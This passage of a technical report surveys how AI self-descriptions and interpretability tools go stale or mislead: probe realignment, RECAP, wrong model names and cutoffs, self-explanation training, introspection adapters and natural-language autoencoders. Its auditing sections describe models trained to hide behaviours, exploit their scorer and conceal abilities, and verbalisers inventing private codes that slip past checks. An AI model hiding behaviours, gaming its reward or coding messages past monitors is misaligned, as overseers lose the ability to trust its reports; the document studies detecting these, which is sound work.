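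Realignment is worth trying first because it takes little compute and worked well in Duan's tests, where it repaired all 111 stale probes in a set of 216. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. This criterion is lenient, but many probes did much better. The personal-data probes returned to an AUROC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations failed, so the map's flexibility alone does not explain the success.

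A realigned probe translates the new activations into the terms of the old network, so unlike a refitted probe, it can miss distinctions that the network has learned since.

Engineers with too many probes to retest can rank them by risk. Duan trained a program to predict how much an update would damage a probe, using facts known beforehand, such as the layer, the type of update and the probe's original accuracy. For types of update not in its training data, the program's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual damage, compared with 0.58 for the best simple table of averages. For a model not in its training data, it was barely more accurate than the table. Duan recommends using the program to decide which probes to retest first, not to replace retesting.

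After adapting a dictionary, engineers also need to check the individual features they rely on. They should look again at which texts activate each feature and test whether it still separates the cases it was named for.

### Training the self-model together with the network

Engineers can train a network and its self-model together instead of repairing the self-model after each update. If the network's predictions of its own activations then get better, the predictor may have learned more about the network, or the network may have become easier to predict.

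Suppose an activation is 0 on half of the inputs and 10 on the rest, and the predictor always predicts 5. Its average squared error is 25. If training narrows the two values to 4 and 6, the error falls to 1, although the predictor still predicts 5. Dividing the error by the activation's variance gives 1 in both cases, which is the score of a predictor that has learned only the average.

Something like this seems to happen in practice. Farrell and colleagues describe experiments by Premakumar and colleagues, who trained networks to classify images or text and, at the same time, to predict the activations of their own inner layers. The networks became simpler and used their parameters more efficiently. The proposed explanation is that simpler activations are easier to predict, so the training rewards a network for simplifying itself.

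Farrell and colleagues' networks had an attention schema, here a module that predicted which parts of an image the network would finally attend to. Training put 95% of the weight on classifying images and 5% on predicting attention. A second network then had to classify recorded patterns of the first network's attention as real or shuffled, a task in which guessing would be right half the time.

| | Judge has a schema | Judge has no schema |
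|---|---|---|
| Observed network has a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Observed network has no schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Giving the judge a schema raised accuracy by 6 points on average, while giving one to the observed network raised it by 22. The schema therefore mainly made the observed network easier for others to read. These scores do not measure how accurately the network predicts its own attention.

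The attention may have been readable for a reason other than the prediction. The schema networks also had a component that switched some attention scores off before the judges saw them, and shuffling may be easier to spot in a pattern with many zeros. Testing a network with the switching component but no training to predict its attention would separate the two explanations.

In another experiment, pairs of networks coloured in a picture together and lost reward whenever both chose the same pixels on the same turn. The average reward was 2.04 when both had a schema, 1.91 when one did and 1.76 when neither did. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema learned to colour more and more pixels while its partner coloured few. Farrell and colleagues take this as a sign that the partner with the schema was easier to predict. The networks could also have divided the labour, with one learning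 to hold back.

### Collapse towards the description

Making a network easier to describe can destroy information. Dingeto trained networks to bring their activations closer to a reconstruction of them. At every strength of this training, facts that probes had been able to read disappeared. Newly fitted probes failed too, so realignment could not have repaired the loss. The networks still predicted text as well as before, so a test of their behaviour would have missed it.

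This happens because a reconstruction leaves things out. If a description of the two-number layer records only length, it reconstructs (1, 1) as (0, 1). Pulling the activation towards the reconstruction shrinks the first number until it is zero for every request. The description then matches the activations perfectly, because training has removed everything the description left out.

### Heads with outside targets

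Dingeto's alternative, RECAP, avoids this by checking the description against facts outside the network. During training, small linear predictors called heads read one layer and predict something that can be computed from the input text, such as which of 64 chosen words appeared recently. The network and the heads learn together to reduce one loss:

total loss = language-modelling loss + w × heads' loss

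The weight w sets how much the heads matter. The heads and network might adapt to each other in ways that no other readout could use, so Dingeto scored the result only with freshly fitted probes.

This precaution proved necessary. Because each of the 512 target words was rare, the first version of the heads reached a low loss by always predicting "absent", and fresh probes recovered no extra information. Giving the positive cases more weight fixed the problem.

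Keeping the self-model current makes the language model slightly worse. The language-modelling loss is measured in nats, and a rise of 0.01 nats means the model gives the correct next piece of text about 1% less probability on average.

| Network | What the heads predict | Fresh probes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, synthetic stories | Facts of the story | 100% accuracy | 0.001 nats |
| Pythia 160M | 64 words | AUROC 0.97–0.99 | 0.010 nats |
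| Pythia 160M | 512 words | AUROC 0.97–0.99 | 0.14–0.20 nats |

Without the heads, fresh probes on Pythia scored 0.77–0.80. The drop in probability was too small to distinguish from zero with 64 words, but it was 13% to 18% with 512 words. The larger drop may be because the layer has only 768 activations.

The heads also have to stay in place during fine-tuning. When Dingeto fine-tuned the 64-word network without them, the AUROC of fresh probes fell from 0.98–0.99 to 0.83–0.85 within 250 steps and was close to the untreated network's level after 2,000. Applying the heads on every tenth step kept the AUROC at 0.85–0.90. So an engineer who trains a network with RECAP can't assume that it will stay readable after another team fine-tunes it.

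By design, RECAP makes the system easier to describe, but only on the chosen topics. For those topics the description is also true, because the targets are facts about the text and can be read from the activations with newly trained probes. The description covers what the network stores, which may have little to do with how the network reaches its answers. The concept networks discussed earlier compute their answers from the named scores, but RECAP does not require the network's computation to pass through the heads. Dingeto found that overwriting activations at the monitored layer barely changed the network's behaviour, and warns that a network could do its real computation elsewhere.

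## Finding outdated and borrowed self-descriptions in language models

Further training can make a language model's statements about itself outdated, as it does with probes. When asked for its name, maker, version, tools, abilities or knowledge cutoff (the date its training data end), a chatbot may give an answer that is true only of an earlier version or of another company's model. The developer's records can show that an answer is wrong, but to correct it, an engineer also needs to find out where it came from.

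### Where the answers come from

A language model can learn little about itself from ordinary web text, because people wrote most of that text before the model existed. It can, though, learn how earlier chatbots described themselves. Developers therefore usually add identity training, in which the model practises giving the right name and maker. Whoever runs the chatbot can also state these facts in a system prompt, which is text the model receives before each conversation.

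| Source of the answer | How it can be wrong after an update |
|---|---|
| Web text about earlier models | The new version repeats its predecessor's name or cutoff |
| Other models' outputs | New training data bring in another model's name |
| Identity training | The developer reuses examples written for the old version |
| System prompt | The operator removes the search tool but leaves the sentence "You can search the web" |

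In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) showed how much can depend on the system prompt. They gave GPT-4o a list of good and bad words and asked it to write "GPT" or "Gemini" after each one. A model with no preference would favour GPT in about half of its pairings.

| Version of GPT-4o | Pairings that favoured GPT |
|---|---|
| Public website | 98.4% |
| Programming interface, no system prompt | 52.7% |
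| The same, with a line saying it is ChatGPT | 94.3% |
| The same, with a line saying it is Gemini | 0.2% |

One line was enough to restore the preference or reverse it. A model giving its correct name on a company's website is therefore weak evidence about the model, because the name may come from the prompt. A forum study with tests from July 2026 found that many models adopt false names. In 29 of the 38 combinations of model and false name it tested, the model gave the false name at least 90% of the time. The models' stated knowledge cutoffs changed to match the false names.

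### How often models give a wrong name

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, made an early attempt to classify these mistakes. Their six types concern the model's name, its maker, its relationship to other companies, its general profile, its abilities, and the links it gives to users. They tested 27 models with a set of 77 questions and found confusion in seven, most often about who had made the model. They stopped questioning a model at its first mistake, so the study shows how many models made mistakes but not how often each model made them.

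Their examples include GPT-4 calling itself GPT-3, which is consistent with an outdated self-description, and Google's Gemini-Pro claiming in Chinese to be a Baidu model. Users had also found Spark, from the Chinese company iFlytek, naming OpenAI as its developer. By the time of the study, Spark answered every identity question with the same correct paragraph. That paragraph is true, but like the leaflet in the loan example, it would stay the same if the model changed.

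Two larger surveys appeared as forum posts in 2026. Both asked models about their identity without a system prompt.

| | March 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 102 | 190 |
| Answers per model | 56 | 320 |
| Languages | English and Chinese | Eight |
| Models that gave another model's name at least once | 36 (38 elsewhere in the post) | About 60% |

The higher figure in August doesn't show that the problem had grown. A model that gives a wrong name in 0.3% of its answers has a 15% chance of doing so at least once in 56 answers, and a 62% chance in 320. In August, the median model was wrong in less than 1% of its answers, while the rate across all answers was about 8%, so a minority of models produced most of the wrong names.

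How often models gave a wrong name depended heavily on the language of the question. English questions produced the fewest wrong names and Japanese ones the most. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models often did so in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese. A tester who asked only in the developer's main language would have missed both problems.

Neither survey was peer-reviewed, and both accessed most of their models through an intermediary, which can affect the results. In the August survey, Opus 4.8 gave significantly more wrong names through Google's cloud service than through Anthropic's own.

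Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, instead used indirect questions designed to draw out a wrong identity. Among 16 models, the share of conversations with a direct false claim ranged from 0% to 82%. The share fell from 61% in Kimi K2.5 to 11% in Kimi K2.6, and from 74% in Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% in Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suggest, but did not test, that the developers strengthened the identity training. Part of the fall could also be evasion, since a model that dodges the question makes no direct false claim. Because the questions were adversarial, the rates are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would see a wrong name.

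### How everyday answers can pass on a name

Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, is an obvious way for a model to pick up a wrong name. A forum experiment from July 2026 tested whether this can happen when the outputs never mention a name:

1. The experimenters took 1,000 everyday questions and collected answers from several "teacher" models.
2. They removed every example that mentioned a model or an AI company.
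3. They fine-tuned other models on the remaining answers.
4. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on answers that people had written.
5. They asked each fine-tuned model 22 questions about its identity, eight times each.

OLMo 3 32B, a downloadable model, called itself Claude 2.8% of the time after fine-tuning on human answers and 52.8% of the time after fine-tuning on answers from Claude Sonnet 4. It had no training as an assistant before the fine-tuning.

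The GPT-4o result shows why a control fine-tuned only on human answers was necessary. OLMo called itself GPT in 25.6% of its answers before fine-tuning and in 70.5% after fine-tuning on GPT-4o output. Human answers alone raised the figure to 45.5%, so they could account for about 20 points of the 45-point increase. Learning to answer questions apparently made the model more likely to give some name, and GPT was the name it had learned best.

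The experimenters think the model recognises a writing style. Web text now contains a lot of chatbot output, often with the chatbot's name nearby, so a model can learn which style goes with which name. To test this, they rewrote Sonnet's answers in clipped "caveman" English. The effect almost disappeared in two of three models, though DeepSeek-V3.1 kept 28 of its 66 points. Pythia, whose training text is older, did not pick up any names. The fine-tuned models also tended to name older, better-known versions instead of their teacher. This fits the idea that the name comes from web text and the teacher supplies only the style.

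This was an exploratory study with one training run per condition. Answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 had little effect on OLMo, and several models that had already been trained as assistants hardly changed. The experiment shows that a model can learn a name from text that doesn't contain it, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

### Claimed and measured knowledge cutoffs

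A tester can measure a model's knowledge cutoff without relying on the model's stated cutoff. *Dated Data* (2024) measured how well models predict newspaper articles from different months. For models whose web data ended in early 2020, predictions began to worsen at that point. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and used a program to find the dates at which each model's score dropped sharply.

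Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, such as share prices and inflation figures. They asked each model to choose the right value from a short list, and in a separate test also asked whether it knew the answer. They defined the end of a model's knowledge as the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed above the midpoint between chance (0.27) and its accuracy for 2015–2020. They defined the end of its claimed knowledge as the last quarter in which it claimed to know the answer at least half as often as it did for 2015–2020.

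| Model | Cutoff according to the model | Cutoff according to the developer | Measured cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 (news) |
| Grok-4 | November 2023 | November 2024 | Late 2024 (news) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 (news) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Early 2023, from its claims about single facts | December 2023 | October 2023 (news), mid-2021 (economic figures) |

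The first row, which combines a measurement by Pęzik and colleagues with the model's own answer from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), shows that such answers can be right. GPT-OSS-120B's answer may be left over from text by or about older models, because it is an OpenAI model and September 2021 was the cutoff of OpenAI's original GPT-4, but nobody has traced the answer's source.

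The row for Llama suggests that a single date may be too simple a description of where a model's knowledge ends. Qian and colleagues conclude that Llama keeps claiming knowledge for seven quarters after its knowledge ends, which is true of economic figures, but on the news questions its knowledge lasted longer than its claims. Web pages repeat a major news story far more often than a monthly exchange rate, so a model may learn the story but not the rate. Claude Sonnet 4's score on news also fell in two steps, in February 2023 and December 2024. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found that OLMo 2 models' answers about recurring events also did not point to one consistent year.

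Models can also understate what they know. GPT-5 chose the right value for 61% of the facts it said it did not know. This is only partly a contradiction, because people also recognise multiple-choice answers that they could not have recalled. But it matters to anyone who uses GPT-5's denials to decide whether it forecast an outcome or already knew it. When the researchers told GPT-5 to answer as if on a past date, its claims to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%.

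### Abilities and trained-in denials

A model's claims about its own abilities should be easy to test, but there seems to be no published study of whether they stay accurate when fine-tuning adds or removes an ability. Models can report using tools they lack, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have used a calculator.

The missing experiment would compare a model's self-descriptions before and after fine-tuning. Suppose engineers fine-tune a model on legal documents, and its score on a set of Polish translations falls from 85% to 40%. Before testing each version, they ask it what share of the translations it will get right. If the fine-tuned model still answers "about 85%", as the original correctly did, its self-description is outdated. The experiment should also include an ability that the fine-tuning improved. Otherwise, a model that now gives lower estimates for every ability would seem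 to have updated its self-description.

Developers may also train a model to make certain statements about its inner life. In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) asked 115 models which creative-writing task they would choose for their own enjoyment, had them do it, and then asked what their thinking had been like. Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations and denied experience in 18.0% of the later reflections. The rates varied widely across models, and those in the Qwen 3.5 family made each kind of denial 82–95% of the time.

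DeTure argues that developers have trained models to misrepresent themselves, which would make the models' other self-reports less trustworthy. DeTure may be right, but did not compare models before and after the supposed training, and so assumes that training is the cause. Developers' records cannot settle whether a model has experiences. A tester can check a model's denial of preferences against its choices, but would need to observe many choices, not just one choice of writing task.

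### Tracing a wrong answer

To find where a wrong self-description comes from, a tester can proceed as follows:

1. Write down the true name, maker, version, cutoff and tools from the release records.
2. Ask the model about them without a system prompt, then with the usual one. Providers sometimes add hidden instructions, which the August survey detected by sending the single word "hi" and checking whether the provider counted more than about ten tokens.
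3. Repeat the questions in several languages and wordings, and count evasions separately from correct answers.
4. Ask leading questions with both real and invented names. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash readily answered "Claude 2.0" when Lehr and colleagues asked which version of Claude they were. If a model also agrees to be "Cobalt", a name the August survey made up, it is probably just going along with the question.
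5. Put the same questions to earlier checkpoints.
6. Compare claims about cutoffs and abilities with measurements.

The tester should record the date of each test. In one forum study, Kimi K3 called itself Claude in four of ten answers on 17 July 2026 and in none three days later. The experimenters suspect that the provider fixed the problem.

An invented example shows how engineers can compare checkpoints to tell an outdated answer from a borrowed one. A company updates its model Alder 1 to Alder 2 in two stages, first training it on newer web text and then fine-tuning it on answers from Birch, another company's model. Alder 2's training data end in June 2025, but it gives its cutoff as June 2024 and sometimes calls itself Birch. June 2024 was the true cutoff of both Alder 1 and Birch, so the date could have come from either. The engineers ask each checkpoint for its cutoff 200 times, without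 a system prompt.

| Checkpoint | Gives June 2024 as its cutoff | Calls itself Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Alder 1 | 92% | 0% |
| After training on newer web text | 90% | 1% |
| After fine-tuning on Birch's answers | 91% | 35% |

Alder 1 already gave the date, which was correct at the time, and Birch's answers hardly changed how often the model gives it, so the date is outdated. The name was never true of any version of Alder and became common only in the last stage, so it is borrowed.

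The table does not show whether the name came from Birch's answers, so the engineers repeat the last stage with human answers to the same questions. If the new version calls itself Birch only 2% of the time, Birch's answers caused most of the problem, and the engineers can replace or rewrite them. If it does so about 35% of the time, fine-tuning of any kind probably weakened Alder's identity training and brought out a name Alder had learned from the web, so the engineers need to repeat that training. Either way, they need new identity examples to correct the date. A system prompt with the right name and date might hide both errors, but they could return whenever someone runs the model without it.

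### Does a wrong name show distillation?

Some researchers treat a wrong name as evidence that a developer trained its model on a competitor's outputs. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used adversarial prompts to get models to contradict their official identity. The base version of Qwen2.5 72B, before assistant training, falsely claimed to be another model in 21.1% of attempts, but the finished version never did. For Llama 3.1 70B, the rate fell from 28.8% to 8.2%. They conclude that base models are more heavily distilled than finished ones.

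That conclusion can't be right if distillation refers to what happened in training. Developers make the finished version by training the base version further, so the finished model's history includes everything that went into the base. Identity training, which teaches a model to stop giving wrong names, better explains the fall. A model that always gives its correct name may therefore still have learned from another model's answers.

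Li, Zhuang and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion. They attributed the wrong names to hallucination rather than copying, because the models that misidentified themselves used words in clearly different proportions from one another. This is good evidence that the models aren't renamed copies of one another, but a model could still have learned partly from another's answers and partly from other text.

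Contaminated web text is a serious rival explanation for wrong names. OLMo 3's training text mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek 65,831 times, and the model called itself GPT in a quarter of its answers before anyone fine-tuned it. In the August survey, nearly all of Kimi K2.5's wrong names were Claude, while Perceptron Mk1's were spread over more than a dozen identities. A consistent wrong name makes a particular source more likely, but heavy contamination from one source could also produce it.

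Training records or account logs would be much better evidence of whether one model was trained on another's outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. If those figures are accurate, they are far stronger evidence than the name Kimi gives itself.

A wrong name also doesn't show that a model is wrong about its own behaviour. When GPT-4o answered as Macbeth in the experiments by Plunkett and colleagues, it reported the weights behind its choices fairly well. A model that uses another model's name doesn't necessarily behave like that model, either. In the July experiment, a Qwen model fine-tuned on Claude's answers called itself Claude 40.3% of the time, but it still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers on the subject, while Claude hedged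 in all five of its own.

To check whether a wrong name is distorting a model's account of its behaviour, a tester can ask for the account once with no name supplied and once with the right name, and measure the behaviour under both conditions. If the account changes but the behaviour does not, the model is probably describing what it has learned about the name.

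## Training a model to describe itself accurately

A developer can train a model to state its own name correctly because the name is in the release records. No such record exists for most of what a model might report about itself, so the developer has to measure the right answer or create it. Researchers have tried four training signals.

| Training signal | What earns a reward | Where the right answers come from |
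|---|---|---|
| Measured causes | Naming what influenced an answer | The trainer changes the input and records whether the answer changes |
| Later behaviour | Predicting what the model will do | The trainer runs the model |
| Implanted changes | Describing a habit or a disturbance | The trainer put it there |
| Reconstruction | Describing an activation so that another network can rebuild it | The activation itself, without labels |

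### Agreement with measured causes

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained two versions of Tulu-2, a model based on Meta's Llama 2, to name the word that had most influenced a classification. To find that word, they blanked out each word in turn and measured how much less probable the original answer became:

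influence of a word = p(original answer | full text) − p(original answer | text without the word)

If a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 for "I hate Mondays" and 0.40 when "hate" is missing, the influence of "hate" is 0.55. The team used the most influential word as the right answer in a training example. They also used that word to build examples of two other kinds of explanation, one that blanks out the word and one that replaces it to reverse the classification.

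An explanation counted as faithful if the edit it implied changed the model's answer. The table gives the share of faithful explanations for the 13-billion-parameter model on a sentiment task.

| The model has to | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Blank it out | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Replace it to reverse the answer | 30.3% | 59.5% |

The first two scores are low partly because the test is hard. Removing one word often leaves the answer unchanged, so even the training examples for these two tasks passed only 30.4% of the time. Training on correct classifications instead of explanations helped little or not at all, so the gain did not come from practice at the task. Training on one kind of explanation also improved the other two, and models trained to name one word did better when they could name several. A few scores fell, including the smaller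 model's score for naming the decisive word in news articles.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which samples several answers, scores each and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. They inserted a random word or a hint about somebody's opinion into a question. An explanation earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that had not, and 0 otherwise. Half the insertions had changed the answer, so a model that always mentioned them would average 0.5.

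The final score is the correlation between influence and mention. A model that mentions 80 of 100 influential insertions and 20 of 100 that had no influence scores 0.6. For random words, training raised the score from near zero to 0.536 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 in Qwen3 8B. For opinions, the paper reports 0.664 and 0.607, but it gives the same two figures for a different experiment, so one pair may be a copying error.

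In that other experiment, the models learned to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. They became fairly good at this, but evidently didn't learn to mention the word's effect in their explanations, which often still claimed that it had made no difference.

The models trained with reinforcement learning also did well on new datasets, but what they learned hardly transferred to another kind of insertion. Llama scored 0.178 on opinions after training on random words, but training on opinions did not help it with random words. Qwen showed no transfer in either direction.

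### Agreement with later behaviour

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* trained models on questions about what they would do, such as whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. A second language model proposed the edits. The program ran the target model several times on both versions of the prompt and recorded whether its usual answer changed. If an edit did not have the intended effect, the second model revised it. Correct predictions earned up to 1 point, with another 0.5 for using the right format.

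If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, the model can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. The study therefore subtracts the score of the best fixed guess from the model's score. Training improved this adjusted score for models from three families.

Training on one type of question often helped with others, but unevenly. Training on long simulated conversations improved two models' predictions about short tasks but made Qwen3 8B's worse. Models trained to imitate correct answers, instead of learning from rewards, failed on types of question not covered in training. The study found no consistent advantage for models predicting themselves, so the improvement may come from better knowledge of how language models in general react to edits.

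### The moving target

In these three studies, nearly all the labels describe the model as it was before training. Suppose engineers find that a model gives in to insistent users 50% of the time and train it to say so. If the training also lowers the rate to 35%, the model's report matches its label but is no longer true.

Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models could learn to report that behaviour, but the training changed how they behaved, so the reports partly described the earlier versions. The gains were also narrow. Training on rates across situations improved reports of such rates, but not predictions made from the exact test questions. Training on single prompts did not improve predictions about general tendencies.

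The obvious remedy is to measure the behaviour again and retrain, but this works only if the behaviour doesn't react too strongly. Take two invented models that both give in 50% of the time at first. In each round, the engineers train the model to report its latest measured rate and then measure it again. Being trained to report a high rate makes both models more stubborn:

- Model A's new rate = 60 − 0.5 × reported rate
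- Model B's new rate = 100 − 1.5 × reported rate

Either model would be accurate if it reported 40%, because it would then give in 40% of the time.

| Round | A reports | A's new rate | A's error | B reports | B's new rate | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 35% | 15 points | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| 2 | 35% | 42.5% | 7.5 points | 25% | 62.5% | 37.5 points |
| 3 | 42.5% | 38.75% | 3.75 points | 62.5% | 6.25% | 56.25 points |

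A's error halves each round, while B's grows by half. When behaviour responds linearly to the report, as it does here, retraining converges only if a one-point change in the report changes the behaviour by less than one point. The engineers could still make B's reports accurate by changing them less each round. If each new report is the average of the last report and the last measured rate, B's errors are 25, 6.25 and about 1.6 points.

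How much this training changes real models' behaviour is unclear. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* found no significant benefit from updating the labels during training, which suggests that the behaviour it measured had not changed much. Cheah and colleagues kept their labels fixed and did not measure any change in behaviour, but they acknowledge that their models' decisions may have moved towards the old labels. For example, if a model learns to say that it was swayed by a teacher's opinion, it might start following teachers more often. Its report would then be true because its behaviour had changed to fit the report.

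### Reports of implanted behaviours

Training a model to describe its behaviour can also change that behaviour. Engineers can avoid this by training the reporting ability into a separate adapter, which they switch on to ask about the model's behaviour and off when the model does its normal work.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, built hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or always choosing the cheapest home. They trained one adapter across these versions to make each describe its own behaviour, then trained it further to make accurate reports more likely. An auditor can attach the adapter to a new model fine-tuned from Llama 3.3 70B.

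The main test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess to them. An auditing program with the adapter found the hidden behaviour in 59% of its attempts, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. An attempt counted as a success if any of ten guesses was right, so a success doesn't necessarily mean the auditor could pick out the right guess.

The adapter transferred to some very different models, but its reports were often incomplete:

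- Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in code. The adapter revealed that they complied with harmful requests in 57.8% of attempts, but it did not mention the code.
- One model had learned 52 ways to exploit the program that scored it. With the adapter it admitted 16 of them, compared with two without, but it never stated that it was trying to get a high score.
- Two models deliberately hid their abilities. With the adapter, 33.0% of their answers reported something of this kind, but so did 15.8% of answers from models with other hidden behaviours. One such answer therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is hiding an ability.

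The adapter is also less useful for learning about the original model. Models with the adapter reported two behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when fine-tuning had added them, but in only 8% and 10% when the original model already had them. Larger models gained more from adapters. In the Qwen3 family, the rate of correct reports on held-out models rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% with 14 billion.

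*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) shows that how well an introspection adapter works depends heavily on the behaviour. Across seven behaviours in Qwen3 14B, the share of correct reports ranged from 100% to zero. Where the adapter failed, the model described a wrong behaviour in more than 95% of its answers, rather than saying that it had nothing to report.

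They instead train a new adapter for each model they audit, as follows:

1. Run the model on its fine-tuning data and on ordinary prompts, and subtract the average activations. The difference is a direction that roughly represents what the model learned.
2. Train the adapter to keep this direction active while the model answers general questions about itself.
3. Add a penalty that keeps the answers in coherent English. Without it, a model that had learned to switch to French might answer in French instead of reporting the habit.

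This method detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of false reports. A random direction produced no correct reports, so the choice of direction matters. But the auditor needs the fine-tuning data, and could look for the behaviour there instead. Kutsyk and Zieliński reply that the reports also revealed broader misbehaviour that was not obvious from the data. The method seems useful for auditing, but its success is weak evidence that the model could have reported the behaviour unaided, because the adapter supplies the relevant direction.

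Trainers can also disturb a model temporarily and teach it to report the disturbance. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) injected a concept into one sentence of a prompt and trained models to say which sentence it was. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters got better at this, and their scores on two standard tests of ability hardly changed. An injection can make a model more likely to answer "yes" in general, and asking for the location avoids this bias. In small models, the bias correlated almost perfectly with apparent detections (0.999).

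### Turning activations into English and back

Nobody can write labels for everything that an ordinary activation contains. Natural-language autoencoders avoid the need for labels by testing whether a description is enough to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two networks that start as copies of the model they describe:

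1. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description.
2. The reconstructor, which has only the earlier layers of the model, reads the description and produces an activation.
3. The reconstructor learns to reduce the squared distance between its activation and the original.
4. The verbaliser earns a higher reward when the distance is smaller.

The usual score is the share of variance explained:

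score = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A score of 0 is no better than always producing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The reward doesn't require the description to be true or readable. The text stays readable because both networks first train on ordinary summaries and the verbaliser is penalised for moving far from that style.

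Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, and their claims are moderate. They report that descriptions became more informative during training, though some gains were small. On one classification test of their system for Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. False claims about the text were common, and their rate stayed roughly constant. The researchers advise readers to look for themes, give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring words, and confirm findings by other methods.

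The descriptions can be useful in this way. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker, so the team suspected faulty training examples. They found some in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

They also tested a description by intervening on the model. Opus was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", and the description included this. They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed in about half of the attempts. This is much better evidence for a claim in a description than a high reconstruction score.

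### Why the score does not certify a claim

Suppose a text's topic accounts for 70% of the variance in some activations, and the town it mentions accounts for the other 30%. If a verbaliser always gets the topic right but invents the town, the reconstructor learns to ignore the town, and the score is 0.7 whether the description names Hull or Leeds. Real systems score in this range, yet every description in this example may contain a false claim.

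Dingeto tested individual claims in descriptions from a released system for Qwen 2.5 7B by replacing each claim with a false alternative and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. A claim counted as grounded if it did, which means only that the reconstruction depended on that claim. The descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect reconstruction, but the test detected grounding in only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims.

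That figure is a lower bound because the test can miss grounded claims. In a separate check, reconstruction recovered a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time. If the test missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would still be about 8%. Probes also recovered specific facts much less accurately than the general topic, so many of the details were probably never in the activation.

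The reconstructor can also depend on a false claim. Suppose a story mentions a gold or silver coin in a green box. The verbaliser writes "red box" when the coin is gold and "blue box" when it is silver, and the reconstructor learns which coin each box colour stands for. The reconstructor then recovers the activation correctly, but a reader is misled about the box's colour and learns nothing about the coin.

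Dingeto found private codes of this kind in all five standard training runs on synthetic texts, and exposed them by replacing the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbaliser's descriptions. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their effect, which they would have lost if the new reconstructor were merely weaker.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden messages in their own systems, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly lowered the score. But a code that uses false content, such as "red box", would probably survive translation, so this check could miss it. Dingeto's result comes from small networks and template stories, so it shows that the training method allows such codes, not that Anthropic's systems use them.

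Rewarding the verbaliser directly for grounded claims did not help either. It raised its score by merging and rearranging sentences, and the audit of individual claims showed no improvement. Dingeto had more success with RECAP, which trains the network being described itself to keep chosen facts readable.

A description might pass all these tests without explaining anything. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction requires only enough information to identify an activation. Similarly, a library shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents.

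Šekrst and Geld's argument is strongest against claims about beliefs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer from the descriptions that Opus sometimes suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested. The descriptions mention testing more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often when the team makes a test more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that tracked only how artificial the prompt looks would change in the same way.

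The descriptions can still be useful for suggesting what to investigate, which is how the technical paper recommends using them. The criticism applies more to Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural language autoencoders*, which Šekrst and Geld quote as describing the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text".

Comparing a description with the input text also has limits, because the text alone cannot rule out that the description is true of the computation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* does not call a description false merely because it mentions dogs when the text is a recipe, though such a description is unlikely to be true of the computation.

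### Deciding whether to accept a trained self-model

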